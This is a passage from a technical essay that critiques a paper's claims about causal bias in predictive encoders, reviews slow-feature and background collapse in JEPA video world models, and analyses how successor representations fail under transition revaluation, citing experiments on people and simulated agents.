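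*Causal Local States* (2026) states that a variable's true causal parents are an optimal set of predictors for it. With finite data, the best predictors can differ from the causal parents, because some causal links hardly affect the forecast and a correlated variable can stand in for a missing cause. Neither qualification helps the system-only encoder here, since temperature's effect on demand accounts for almost all of the predictable variation.

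Liu's supplementary calculations support this reading. In one of them, the comparison from the previous section, temperature alone forecasts the next demand figure much better than demand alone does. Liu presents this as the failure "in its sharpest form", because even a loss restricted to the system leads the encoder to represent the driver. A more natural conclusion is that forecasting demand requires knowing the temperature. Liu also calculates which single number best forecasts both variables at once, and this too is almost pure temperature (−0.03 s + 1.00 e). This result is sounder than Theorem 1 because the target is fixed, so shrinking the latent does not reduce the loss.

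In training, forecasting demand from Liu's unit-norm optimum gives an error of 2.29, barely better than the 2.31 from always forecasting zero. The unit-variance latent, which relies on the driver, gives an error of 0.062. After the driver shift from the previous section, without any refitting, that error rises only to 0.065, while the system-only predictor's rises to 0.208. Encoding the driver made the forecast both more accurate and more robust to a change in the driver, the opposite of what Liu's account suggests. However, it also made the forecast vulnerable to a mechanism shift, and the error rises to about 4.05 when c changes sign.

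### The neural and high-dimensional runs

Liu states no variance constraint for the neural encoders, not even unit norm. Without such a constraint, the encoders could lower their error under latent self-prediction by shrinking their output. Dividing the output by 12 would cut the squared error by 99.3%, the same improvement Liu reports over the best linear encoder.

Joint training makes this outcome likely. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies two features of training that prevent collapse: no gradient flows through the prediction target, and the predictor is the best one for the current encoder at each step. When either is missing, the latent starts to collapse. Liu describes optimising the encoder and predictor jointly but mentions neither safeguard.

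A better choice of latent could account for some of the gain, but probably not all of it. The data in the worked example are Gaussian, so no nonlinear encoder can produce a more predictable latent than the best linear encoder. At the variance of Liu's linear optimum, this means the error cannot fall below 2.6% of the linear optimum's error. Liu's average over all the systems is 0.7%. Some systems in the sweep may have lower limits than the worked example, so only the variances of the trained latents would settle the question.

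If the latents did collapse, the fidelity scores mean little. Each score is a ratio of sensitivities, which is still defined when both are tiny. Networks with no bias towards either input would average 0.5 by symmetry, very close to Liu's mean of 0.49. Most runs are more sensitive to the driver, with 63.5% scoring below 0.5. But only 0.6% score below 0.30, so encoders that are nearly insensitive to the system are even rarer than those nearly insensitive to the driver.

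The description of the sweep doesn't match its results either. Liu reports keeping only systems in which |c| is smaller than 1 minus the larger persistence. That rule doesn't depend on the noise ratio, which has five settings, so the number of systems kept must be a multiple of five. The reported number is 539, but a direct count gives 380. The systems Liu lists as highest in fidelity break the rule (c = −0.95 with a persistence of 0.95), and those listed as lowest have a coupling of 0.98, which isn't among the values in the sweep.

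A more serious problem is that the errors reported for the runs with many drivers are larger than the construction Liu describes allows. An encoder's error can never exceed the variance of its latent, because always forecasting the average gives an error equal to that variance. In Liu's construction, the variance of s is at most about 0.49 with 10 drivers and 0.35 with 100, so the system-only encoder's error cannot exceed those values. Yet Liu reports that it exceeds the optimum's error by 0.60 on average with 10 drivers and by 1.17 with 100.

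The near-zero fidelity can't be right in every case either. Each driver receives fresh noise of variance 0.10 at every step, so a unit-norm encoder that ignores s has an error of at least 0.10. In a third of the configurations the coupling is ±0.10, and the total variance of s is about 0.055 or less. The system-only encoder therefore beats every "causally blind" one in those cases, and a search for the minimum should have found it. The published numbers don't follow from the set-up described in the text, though Liu's code may implement something different.

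### The recurrent networks and the noise floor

Liu acknowledges that the encoder result in the GRU experiment is weak. The "environment-dominant" label is based on the strongest correlation with the force divided by the strongest correlation with the oscillator, a ratio that mostly lies between 0.99 and 1.05. With a threshold of 1.05 instead of 1, only one of the 51 unrestricted networks and none of the 49 grounded ones would count as environment-dominant. Even at the original threshold, the 55% figure for unrestricted networks has a confidence interval from 41% to 68%, so they show no clear preference. Because these networks had to forecast both variables, one would expect a roughly even split. The number of networks is also unclear, since Liu's grid contains 120 and Liu reports excluding three, but the results cover 100.

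Liu puts more trust in the error inflation of 1.82 against 1.00, and the two distributions are indeed well separated. But the two groups forecast different things. At each step the oscillator receives noise with a standard deviation proportional to 0.3, and the force receives noise proportional to 0.2, which the shift doubles to 0.4. Nobody can forecast this noise. If Liu scored each network on its own outputs, a perfect predictor of both variables would see its error multiplied by

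(0.3² + 0.4²) / (0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.25 / 0.13 = 1.92

A perfect predictor of the oscillator alone would have a ratio of 0.3² / 0.3² = 1.00. Liu's medians are 1.82 and 1.00.

A flawless model would thus have looked slightly more fragile than Liu's unrestricted networks, even though its regret would be zero before and after the shift, as in the earlier case of the rooftop solar panels. This similarity doesn't prove that noise caused the whole effect, because real networks also make avoidable errors, which can grow when the force changes. Absolute errors would help to separate noise from avoidable error, since the noise floor before the shift is known to be 0.000325, summed over both variables. The conclusion would also change if Liu scored both groups on the oscillator alone. An inflation of 1.82 would then be a real loss of accuracy, because the oscillator's own noise never changed.

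The experiment gives no good evidence that operational grounding makes a representation more robust, because dropping a noisy variable from the score removes that variable's noise from the error regardless of what the representation contains.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

More runs would not fix these problems. Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) show why in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, where they retest a related claim of their own. They had found that the weights of a forecasting network seemed to reveal which variables influence which, and that adding data from interventions improved the result more for their network than for a standard regression method. The advantage held over 20 seeds in all 12 configurations, with p-values below 10⁻⁵. But the interventional arm also contained more data, a confound that extra seeds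 could not remove. Once they gave the purely observational arm the same amount of data, roughly 60% of the advantage disappeared, and most of the rest vanished when they used standard interventions that hold a variable constant.

The most important control for Liu's encoder claim is the latent's variance. Pendharkar's study is a useful example to follow, because all its objectives used an identical encoder and the latent-prediction objectives included a term that keeps the latent's variance up. Pendharkar also reported each latent's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses. In the main experiment, this stayed between 38 and 42 for the encoders that had dropped the patch, so they had lost one feature but had not collapsed altogether. The study is small, with three seeds and synthetic images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, but its comparison isolates the effect of the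 objective.

A test of Liu's thesis would need the same controls. The latent would also have to be the same size in every condition, and large enough to hold both variables in at least one of them. The test should vary persistence and causal role separately. For example, a slow variable could be a cause of the target in one condition, an effect of it in another, and unconnected to it in a third. If encoders favour the slow variable in all three, the bias is towards persistence. Only a difference between the conditions would show that causal position matters.

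A test of the robustness claim should let each network forecast whatever its training loss requires, but score only the oscillator forecasts, under the same noise before and after the shift. To measure regret, it should also compare each network with a counterpart trained on the new dynamics. Liu changed the force's decay rate and noise together, but the test should vary them in separate runs.

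## Video models that encode a fixed background instead of the moving object

The bias towards persistent variables in Liu's linear example also affects models that learn from video. When a fixed camera films a robot arm in a kitchen, the arm moves from frame to frame while the kitchen stays the same. A latent that describes only the kitchen is therefore very easy to forecast but useless for controlling the arm. Researchers have studied this failure mainly in joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 and which forecast latents instead of pixels.

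### How a JEPA learns

A JEPA trains on pairs of consecutive frames, x(t) and x(t+1), from many clips. A training step goes like this:

1. The encoder turns the two frames into latents, z(t) and z(t+1).
2. The predictor forecasts z(t+1) from z(t) and, if the data include it, from the action a(t) taken between the frames.
3. The loss is the squared distance between the forecast and z(t+1), plus a weighted penalty that keeps the latents from all becoming equal.
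4. The training algorithm adjusts the encoder and the predictor together to lower the loss.

A model that reconstructs every pixel has to represent every tile on the kitchen wall, whereas a JEPA can leave out such detail. But the JEPA's encoder also produces the prediction target, so without the penalty it could collapse to the constant latent described earlier.

Several methods prevent this collapse. VICReg penalises any latent coordinate whose standard deviation across a batch falls below a threshold, and also penalises correlations between coordinates. SIGReg pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. SimCLR uses a contrastive loss, which requires the forecast to be closer to the true next latent than to the latents of other frames (negatives). VICReg or SIGReg would have ruled out the barely varying latent in Liu's example.

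### A batch that passes the test

None of these methods prevents an encoder from representing a fixed background, such as a kitchen, instead of the moving object. For example, a dataset might contain four three-frame clips of a dot moving along a line in front of two background pixels. The background stays constant within each clip but differs between clips, and the encoder could copy just those two pixels.

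| Clip | Background pixels | Dot position in frames 1, 2, 3 | Latent in frames 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | (1, 1) each time |
| B | 1, −1 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | (1, −1) each time |
| C | −1, 1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 | (−1, 1) each time |
| D | −1, −1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | (−1, −1) each time |

A predictor that returns its input unchanged has zero error. In every frame, each latent coordinate takes the values 1, 1, −1 and −1 in some order across the four clips, so its standard deviation is 1.15, above a VICReg threshold of 1. The products of the two coordinates are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which sum to zero, so the coordinates are uncorrelated. The total loss is therefore zero, even though the latents contain no information about where the dot is. A contrastive loss that uses the other clips as negatives would not prevent this either, because the forecast for clip A matches A's next latent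 and none of the others.

The error would also stay at zero if the dot began to obey a different law of motion, so this encoder would be perfectly robust if robustness meant only that the error doesn't change. Researchers therefore can't tell from a JEPA's prediction error whether its latents are useful, before or after a shift. To find out, they freeze the encoder and train a small model, called a probe, to recover a known quantity, such as the dot's position, from the latents.

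### The moving dot

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, described this copying solution and tested whether trained models learn it. Their clips had 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels and showed a blurred dot that moved by a recorded action at each step. The background was either random pixel noise or a photograph, and it either changed at every frame or stayed fixed within a clip but changed between clips. They trained on a million clips, tuned each method separately for every type and strength of noise, and used a linear probe to recover the dot's position.

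When the background changed at every frame, the JEPAs located the dot about as well as a model trained to reconstruct pixels, or better. With a fixed background, the JEPAs failed, while the reconstruction model kept working until the noise was more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot. The training and test clips had the same kind of background, so there was no distribution shift.

A follow-up experiment replaced the background with two extra dots, each on its own colour channel. One dot followed the recorded actions, another moved at random, and the third stood still. The table gives the probe's root-mean-square error for each dot's position, in a square with sides of length 1.

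| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Trained directly on positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

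The VICReg model located the controlled dot less accurately than an untrained network did. SimCLR did somewhat better, with an error of 0.193. That is close to the 0.180 that even direct training reached on the random dot, whose starting point is visible but whose later moves are unpredictable. SimCLR may therefore have encoded roughly where the controlled dot started without tracking its movements.

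In this environment, the controlled dot is just as predictable as the stationary one. The controlled dot's next position is its current position plus the action, which the predictor receives, so a latent that tracked this dot could also reach zero prediction error. Training nevertheless produced a latent that encoded the stationary dot.

### Slow noise and the choice of negatives

Real nuisances usually change gradually, as when light fades over minutes or dust settles on a lens. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) added noise with an adjustable correlation time τ, ranging from fresh noise at every frame to a pattern that stays fixed throughout a clip. They used the simulated dot with SimCLR, and real videos of a swinging pendulum with DySIB, a different contrastive method that compresses pairs of frames into a few numbers.

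The standard version of both methods takes its negatives from other clips. As the noise in the dot videos changed more slowly, the error in locating the dot rose towards that of random guessing. Longer clips did not help, since they only repeat the same background more often. The same failure occurred on the pendulum videos with fixed noise, and it is visible in the latent. In clean videos, a two-number latent forms a ring, and position around the ring corresponds to the pendulum's angle. Fixed noise breaks the ring into separate clusters, one for each clip.

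Gulati and Nemenman fix this by drawing the negatives from other moments of the same clip. In the batch above, the model would have to pick frame 2 of clip A from A's three frames. An encoder that copies the background gives all three the latent (1, 1), so the model can only guess, with a loss of log 3, or about 1.10. To do better, the encoder has to output something that changes during the clip, and in clip A only the dot does. The standard loss rewards any information the forecast carries about the next latent, including which clip it belongs to, whereas the modified loss rewards only the information the forecast adds when the clip is already known.

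This change reduced the probe errors under fixed noise to about those of a network trained directly on the positions or angles, for both the dot and the pendulum. The dot's error still peaks when τ is close to the clip's length. Noise that slow is still predictable from one frame to the next, but it varies enough within the clip to distinguish frames. The peak shrinks as clips get longer.

The remedy requires each clip to show the system in a wide range of states. If a pendulum completes more than one swing, the loss also pushes apart frames in which it is in the same state. The results cover only contrastive losses, though *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) adds a similar within-scene comparison to LeWorldModel (LeWM), a JEPA that relies on SIGReg. Without this comparison, LeWM's latents clustered by background in robot videos with varied backgrounds,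 and its planning became much worse.

### Why anti-collapse penalties cannot exclude the background

Sobal and colleagues' copying solution assumes Gaussian background noise and a VICReg or SimCLR loss. An appendix by Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, generalises it. They divide the content of a video into three parts:

- the background, which is constant within an episode, varies between episodes and is visible in any single frame
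- the foreground, which responds to the agent's actions, possibly with some randomness
- distractors, which move unpredictably and ignore the actions

Slow-feature collapse occurs when a latent depends only on the background. The paper's first result covers any penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of single latents, regardless of when in a clip each one occurs. Examples include VICReg's variance and covariance terms and SIGReg in its ideal form. For every such penalty, some collapsed encoder has zero prediction error and zero penalty.

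The proof constructs that encoder. If backgrounds vary continuously, one function can map them to numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a second can transform those numbers to match whatever distribution the penalty requires, such as a Gaussian. The latent stays constant within each episode, so copying it forward predicts the next latent perfectly. Real datasets contain a finite number of scenes, but with enough of them, a test on a small batch can't distinguish the latents from the required distribution. The construction fails if every episode has the same background. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues needed no extra safeguard in their fixed-camera simulations.

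A second result is that a latent can reach zero error exactly when its next value is a function of its current value and the action. The background meets this condition, but so does an object that responds to actions without randomness. Collapse is therefore one of several optima, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rank them. They nevertheless say that it accounts for the order of Sobal and colleagues' errors on the three dots, but it doesn't explain why the error was 0.277 for the controlled dot and 0.066 for the stationary one. The controlled dot moves without randomness, so under the theorem both dots can reach zero error.

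When encoding the background and encoding the object satisfy the training objective equally well, something else about training must determine which one the model learns. Zhang and colleagues attribute the preference for the background to an implicit bias of the training process. This bias may arise because copying a latent forward is easier to learn than predicting what an action does. Gulati and Nemenman point out that the background also provides the variation between clips that the contrastive loss requires. In the dot experiments, the latent had 512 coordinates, and a noisy background has hundreds of independent values to encode, while the dot has two.

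### Predicting the action from two latents

To prevent collapse, Zhang and colleagues add an inverse dynamics loss, which trains the model to predict the action a(t) from z(t) and z(t+1). In clip A the dot moves by 0.1 and then by 0.2, but a collapsed encoder produces the pair (1, 1) both times, so no function of that pair can recover both moves. The best guess is the average action for that background, so the error cannot fall below the variance of the actions around that average. If actions have unit variance and the scene reveals nothing about them, the minimum error is 1. With the weight of 50 that Zhang and colleagues used in one experiment, collapse would then add 50 to the loss.

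The experiments used DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the scene, lighting and objects change from episode to episode. The plans could not be run on the original robots, so they were scored by how closely each planned path followed the human operator's. A score of 0% is no better than keeping the arm still, and 100% is an exact match with the operator. The single-level model scored about 31% with inverse dynamics, while the best setting without it peaked at about 8% and ended at −81%. Changes within an episode accounted for about 1% of the latent's variance in the collapsed models, compared with 12% in the working model.

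The usual check for collapse, which measures how many independent directions the latents use, did not detect the problem. In another set of runs, models with SIGReg but without inverse dynamics still had latents that used many independent directions, but their plans were hardly better than leaving the arm still. These experiments used only 16 test clips, and Zhang and colleagues use the score only to judge which planner is better, not by how much.

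Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding change in the latent over time, which needs no record of actions. This stopped the predictor from merely copying, but planning with any of these models was not clearly better than keeping the arm still. Larger rewards created the opposite problem, with nearly all of the latent's variance coming from changes within episodes, and planning still failed.

Inverse dynamics also has a drawback, because it keeps only what actions affect. In Sobal and colleagues' experiment, it encoded the controlled dot but not the stationary one. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a version of the video game Pong where the actions move the two bats. A probe error of 0 means perfect recovery, and an error of about 1 is no better than guessing the average. A model that relied on inverse dynamics had errors of 0.002 for the bats and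 1.00 for both the ball and the score. LeWM with default settings had errors of 1.00 for the bats and 0.003 for the score, and it also failed to encode the ball.

The Pong results also show that collapse can be avoided. When Karmann and colleagues tuned LeWM's settings and applied SIGReg to all frames together instead of one time step at a time, all three errors fell to 0.012 or less. Pooling time steps penalises latents that repeat within a clip, but Zhang and colleagues calculated that this penalty is small, and on DROID it only delayed the collapse. Karmann and colleagues' own method, which makes the latents predict a summary of the difference between consecutive frames, recovered all three features in Pong without needing the actions as input.

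### When the background changes only at test time

A model can also fail because of the background even when its latent encodes the object. In *Flow-JEPA*, Huo, Song and Luo (2026) trained models on clean images and then added a patch of noise to the background at test time, away from the robot and the objects it had to move. The physics stayed the same, so this is a pure nuisance shift. LeWM's average success rate on four simulated planning tasks fell from 86% to 67%. The largest drop, from 96% to 58%, was on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

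LeWM's latent must have kept the objects, because the model succeeded so often on clean images. Huo and colleagues suggest that the problem is the predictor. Noise moves the latent outside the range the predictor was trained on, and the model then uses each faulty prediction to make the next. Flow-JEPA starts from random values for the entire future sequence of latents and learns to move them step by step towards the true sequence, so its predictor trains on many latents that differ from the true ones. Its average success fell only from 92% to 86%.

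The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from Push-T, where Huo and colleagues froze an encoder trained with the usual step-by-step predictor and trained only the new predictor on top of it. With the same search budget, this combination succeeded 90% of the time under noise, compared with 60% for LeWM. That result would have been impossible if the encoder had discarded the block, because no predictor can restore missing information.

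The advantage disappeared when the noise patch on Push-T was 3.5 times as wide, with both models succeeding only 8% of the time. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts, so a figure near 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Huo and colleagues note that they did not separate the effect of forecasting the whole sequence at once from that of training on noisy latents.

| Experiment | Background at test time | Is the object in the latent? | Failure |
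|---|---|---|---|
| Sobal and colleagues, fixed noise | Same kind as in training | The probe cannot locate it | Encoding |
| Gulati and Nemenman, negatives from other clips | Same kind as in training | The probe is close to random guessing | Encoding |
| Zhang and colleagues, no inverse dynamics | Same kind as in training | About 1% of variance is within episodes | Encoding |
| Huo and colleagues, LeWM | Noise absent from training | Enough for 86% success on clean images | Nuisance shift |

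*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) gives another example of a nuisance shift. DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen, pretrained image encoder, no longer reached its goal in a maze after the background changed at test time. Slow-feature collapse can't explain this failure, because DINO-WM's prediction loss never trained the encoder.

### Slow features worth keeping

Slowness alone does not show whether a feature matters. Wallpaper is slow and irrelevant, but the slow variable in the demand system was the temperature, which was necessary for the robust one-step forecast. In Pong, the score is a slow effect of where the ball went, and default LeWM kept the score but lost the ball's position.

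Zhang and colleagues' main experiments show that slow features can be useful. H-JEPA stacks several JEPAs, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. In a task where a four-legged robot crosses a maze, the higher levels lost the position of the robot's fast-swinging legs but kept its place in the maze. A three-level model reached the goal in 73% of attempts, compared with 18% for a single-level one. The higher levels could do without the leg positions because the lowest level still represented them.

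In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) give a more general account of which features a JEPA keeps. They argue that training selects features as a set. Among the sets that fit in the latent, an ideally trained encoder keeps the one whose current values carry the most information about its own next values. Which features count as slow then depends on the time between frames, and the encoder can keep even an unpredictable feature if it helps to predict others. Their example is a traffic light that changes at random but determines whether a cyclist stops. In trained models, they found that such a feature became easier to decode as it became more useful for predicting the rest. The reward cue that Pendharkar's encoders dropped, by contrast, predicted nothing else in the images.

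A small calculation shows how this applies to slow causes. Suppose the latent can hold two bits. In each clip, a block slides to the other side of a room at every step if the floor is icy and stays put if the floor is dry. Half the clips have an icy floor, and the floor never changes within a clip.

| Contents of the latent | Information about its own next value |
|---|---|
| Two bits of wallpaper | 2 bits |
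| Floor and block | 2 bits |
| One bit of wallpaper and the block | 1 bit |

Encoding a slow cause, such as the floor, improves the loss more than encoding an irrelevant constant, such as the wallpaper, only if the latent also represents what the cause affects. If the latent already encodes the block, adding the floor helps more than adding the wallpaper, because the block's next position depends on the floor. But encoding two bits of wallpaper gives the same loss as encoding the floor and the block together. Inverse dynamics and negatives from the same clip can both help, because they push the encoder to represent the moving block, which makes the floor useful for forecasting it.

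As with temperature and scarf sales, the difference between the floor and the wallpaper is causal, and passive video may not reveal it. If every room with an icy floor also had blue wallpaper, either feature would predict the block's motion equally well until someone changed the wallpaper.

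## The successor representation when transitions are rerouted

The JEPAs that encoded the background failed because their latents left something out. A representation that includes everything that matters for the future, with exact values, can also fail when a single transition changes. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a convenient example because the whole latent fits in a small table.

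The successor representation comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from experience which actions bring reward. The environment is always in one of a finite number of states, such as the squares of a maze. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

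For every state, the successor representation stores the expected discounted number of visits to every other state, and to the state itself. Let T be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the agent's policy. The probabilities for k steps ahead are then the entries of Tᵏ, and adding them up with the discount gives

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

The identity matrix I counts the visit the agent is making now. The last form is the matrix version of the school formula 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x). If the vector r lists the reward in each state, the values are

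V = M r

The value of a state is the sum, over all states, of the discounted number of times the agent will visit each one multiplied by the reward there. *Reward Bases* (2024) derives this by regrouping the terms of the discounted sum, and notes that an agent that has stored M can recompute every value as soon as the rewards change.

Each row of M is the latent for one state. It gives the exact expected discounted future visits from that state, so M predicts those visits optimally under squared error as long as the transitions and the policy stay as they were in training.

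### Two chains and two kinds of change

Take six states in two chains, 1 → 3 → 5 and 2 → 4 → 6. An episode ends after state 5, which pays 10, or state 6, which pays 1. With γ = 0.9, the successor representation looks like this:

| Starting state | Visits to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 | to 6 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
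| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the two rewards are swapped, and the agent finds out by landing directly in states 5 and 6. Two entries of r change and M stays correct. Multiplying M by the new r gives 0.81 for state 1 and 8.1 for state 2, although the agent has not revisited either state. Psychologists call this test reward revaluation.

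In transition revaluation the rewards stay put and the links out of 3 and 4 trade places, so that 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. The true values of states 1 and 2 are again 0.81 and 8.1. But suppose the agent experiences the change only from states 3 and 4. The usual way to learn M, temporal-difference learning, responds to a move from s to s′ by shifting row s a fraction α of the way towards

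(1 for s, 0 for every other state) + γ × row s′

Repeated moves out of states 3 and 4 correct the rows for those states. The rows for states 1 and 2 don't change, because the rule updates only the row of the state the agent has just left. The agent then correctly prefers state 4 to state 3, but it still values state 1 at 8.1 and state 2 at 0.81, so it wrongly chooses state 1 when offered both.

An agent that stores the one-step transitions T only has to correct two links. Its records for 1 → 3 and 2 → 4 are still accurate. To choose a starting state, it plans by following the links forward, and gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 for state 1 and 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 for state 2. Planning takes time at every decision, whereas an agent using the successor representation only has to multiply a row by r.

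The number of entries that become wrong grows with the length of the chain. A chain of 100 states has 99 links, but its successor representation has 5,050 nonzero entries. If the link out of state 50 is rerouted, 2,500 of those entries become wrong, and experience at state 50 alone corrects only the 50 in its own row. Only one mechanism has changed, consistent with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, but M has no entry that belongs to that mechanism alone. In the small example, the entry of 0.81 for going from state 1 to state 5 is the product of γ², the probability of going from 1 to 3, and the probability of going from 3 to 5. The two-step demand forecast was vulnerable for the same reason, since it multiplied the households' response by the persistence of the weather.

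M has not lost any information about the separate links. Before the change, anyone could recover them with T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. Even a repair without another visit to state 1 is possible, because whatever follows state 3 enters row 1 in proportion to the discounted chance of reaching 3:

new row 1 = old row 1 + [M(1,3) / M(3,3)] × (new row 3 − old row 3)

This correctly moves the 0.81 from state 5 to state 6. But the agent would have to keep the old row for state 3 and know that the change happened there, and the temporal-difference rule doesn't make this calculation. After the rule has updated only rows 3 and 4, the table no longer describes any possible environment, because solving it for T gives a probability of −0.9 for moving directly from state 1 to state 6.

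This case is useful because it leaves few possible explanations for the failure. The agent observes every state, so there are no hidden dynamics, and M was an exact long-range summary before the change. M failed because each stored number merged several mechanisms, and the learning rule could correct that number only as a whole, from the state it belongs to.

### Detours in a maze, and repair by replay

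In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated both kinds of change in grid mazes, modelled on Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. In the latent learning task, the agent first wandered at random and learned M. The simulation then placed the agent repeatedly at a rewarded square, without letting it walk there from anywhere else. On the first test from the starting position, the successor representation produced the shortest path. A simpler learner that stored only the values of squares could not do this, even with one step of lookahead.

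In the detour task, Russek and colleagues blocked the shortest path and let the agent discover the barrier only from the square next to it. The successor representation's row for that square changed, but the rows for the squares between it and the start did not, so the agent headed for the barrier again. Russek and colleagues report that when an algorithm fails one of their tasks, no choice of learning rates or other parameters fixes the failure.

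Their first remedy is to store one-step transitions and recompute M = (I − γT)⁻¹ before each decision. This solves the detour task but fails a third test, policy revaluation. T describes where the agent's usual actions lead, so it depends on both the maze's layout and the agent's habits. In this test, after many trips to one reward, the agent learned of a larger one in a corner that its usual route avoided. M predicted almost no visits to that corner, so the larger reward barely changed the agent's value estimates. Updating values immediately after a reward change therefore gives correct values for the old policy, which may no longer be sensible. Lucas similarly criticised economic forecasts that assumed people would behave the same way after a change in government policy.

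The second remedy is replay, in which the agent stores each transition it experiences and, between decisions, reapplies the learning rule to samples from this memory. Russek and colleagues call the method SR-Dyna, after Richard Sutton's Dyna, an earlier design that also learns from replay. SR-Dyna stores predictions for state-action pairs, and each replayed update assumes that the agent will next take the best action under current rewards, regardless of which action it actually took. SR-Dyna found the larger reward in the policy task after 10,000 replayed samples, and with enough replay it passed all three tests.

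With too little replay, the successor representation agent still passed the latent learning test but failed the other two. Dyna-Q, which replays experience to update action values directly, failed all three under the same condition. An agent without time to update its successor representation can therefore still adapt to new rewards, but not to other changes.

In the six-state example, suppose the rows for states 3 and 4 are already correct and the learning rate α is 0.1. Each replay of the remembered move from 1 to 3 then removes a tenth of the remaining error in row 1, and each replay of the move from 2 to 4 does the same for row 2. After six replays of each move, the agent still prefers state 1, by 4.68 to 4.23, but the seventh replay of each reverses the preference.

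In a longer chain, replay corrects the representation fastest when it starts at the changed link and works backwards, because replaying a move into a state whose row is still wrong copies the error. The memory also contains old moves from 3 to 5, and replaying those undoes the correction. SR-Dyna reduces this effect by sampling recent transitions more often. Refitting the demand model on pooled data had the same problem, since the old observations outweighed the new ones. Replay also requires a record of individual transitions, so the agent regains its flexibility by storing much of the information that a one-step model would have held.

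### People adapt to new rewards better than to new routes

Researchers can look for successor representations in people by comparing how they respond to reward revaluation and transition revaluation. A learner relying on a successor representation would adapt to changed rewards but not to changed transitions. Model-based learners plan from one-step transitions, while model-free learners store only values. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024), researchers traditionally used both kinds of revaluation to measure model-based learning, since both change a reward that lies some steps away from the choice.

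Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, gave people almost exactly the six-state problem. Each state was a picture of a face, a scene or an object. In the learning phase, participants watched two sequences of three pictures that led to different rewards, and rated which starting picture they preferred. In the relearning phase, every sequence began at its middle picture. Either the rewards were swapped, the links from the middle pictures to the last ones were swapped, or nothing changed. Participants then rated the starting pictures again, without having seen them since the change. The revaluation score measured how far their preference had moved towards the newly better start.

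Each person played 20 games, eight with reward changes, eight with transition changes and four controls. Momennejad and colleagues recruited 69 people and analysed 58, excluding those who did not finish or who paid too little attention to the pictures. Scores were higher after reward changes than after transition changes (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01), but scores after transition changes were also far above those in the control games (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001). Dividing each t by the square root of 58 gives standardised differences of about 0.38 and 1.19. So the gap that points to a successor representation is much smaller than the adaptation to transition changes, which a pure successor representation could not produce.

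Momennejad and colleagues infer from this pattern that participants used a mixture of strategies. A purely model-based learner would adapt equally well to both changes, while a purely model-free one would adapt to neither, because nobody revisited the starting pictures. A mixture of these two would also adapt equally well to both changes, so it can't explain the difference. A mixture of a successor representation and model-based planning can, because both handle new rewards but only planning handles new links. Participants also took longer to answer after transition changes than after reward changes, as expected if they had to plan more.

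The second experiment addressed the possibility that people simply find it harder to learn about links than about rewards. It included a policy revaluation condition, in which only the rewards changed, but this changed the best action at an intermediate state. Participants moved an avatar through the rooms of a castle, choosing a door in the first room and another in the second. Momennejad and colleagues recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who had not learned the best route in at least one game, leaving 88. After relearning from the later rooms, each participant made a single choice from the first room, and the researchers measured whether they switched doors.

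| Comparison | Log-odds difference | Odds of switching, as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reward change against control | 3.11 | 22 |
| Policy change against control | 2.45 | 12 |
| Transition change against control | 2.31 | 10 |
| Policy change against reward change | −0.66 | 0.52 |
| Transition change against reward change | −0.80 | 0.45 |

People adapted to policy changes about as well as to transition changes (p = 0.58 for the difference), and to both less well than to reward changes. If the difficulty lay only in learning about links, policy changes should have been as easy as reward changes. This result is stronger evidence than the mixture model's good fit in the first experiment. Momennejad and colleagues fitted that model's two parameters, overall scale and mixing weight, to three average scores, and every model predicts zero for the control games. The mixture model could therefore match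 nearly any pair of values for the other two scores, as long as people adapted better to reward changes than to transition changes.

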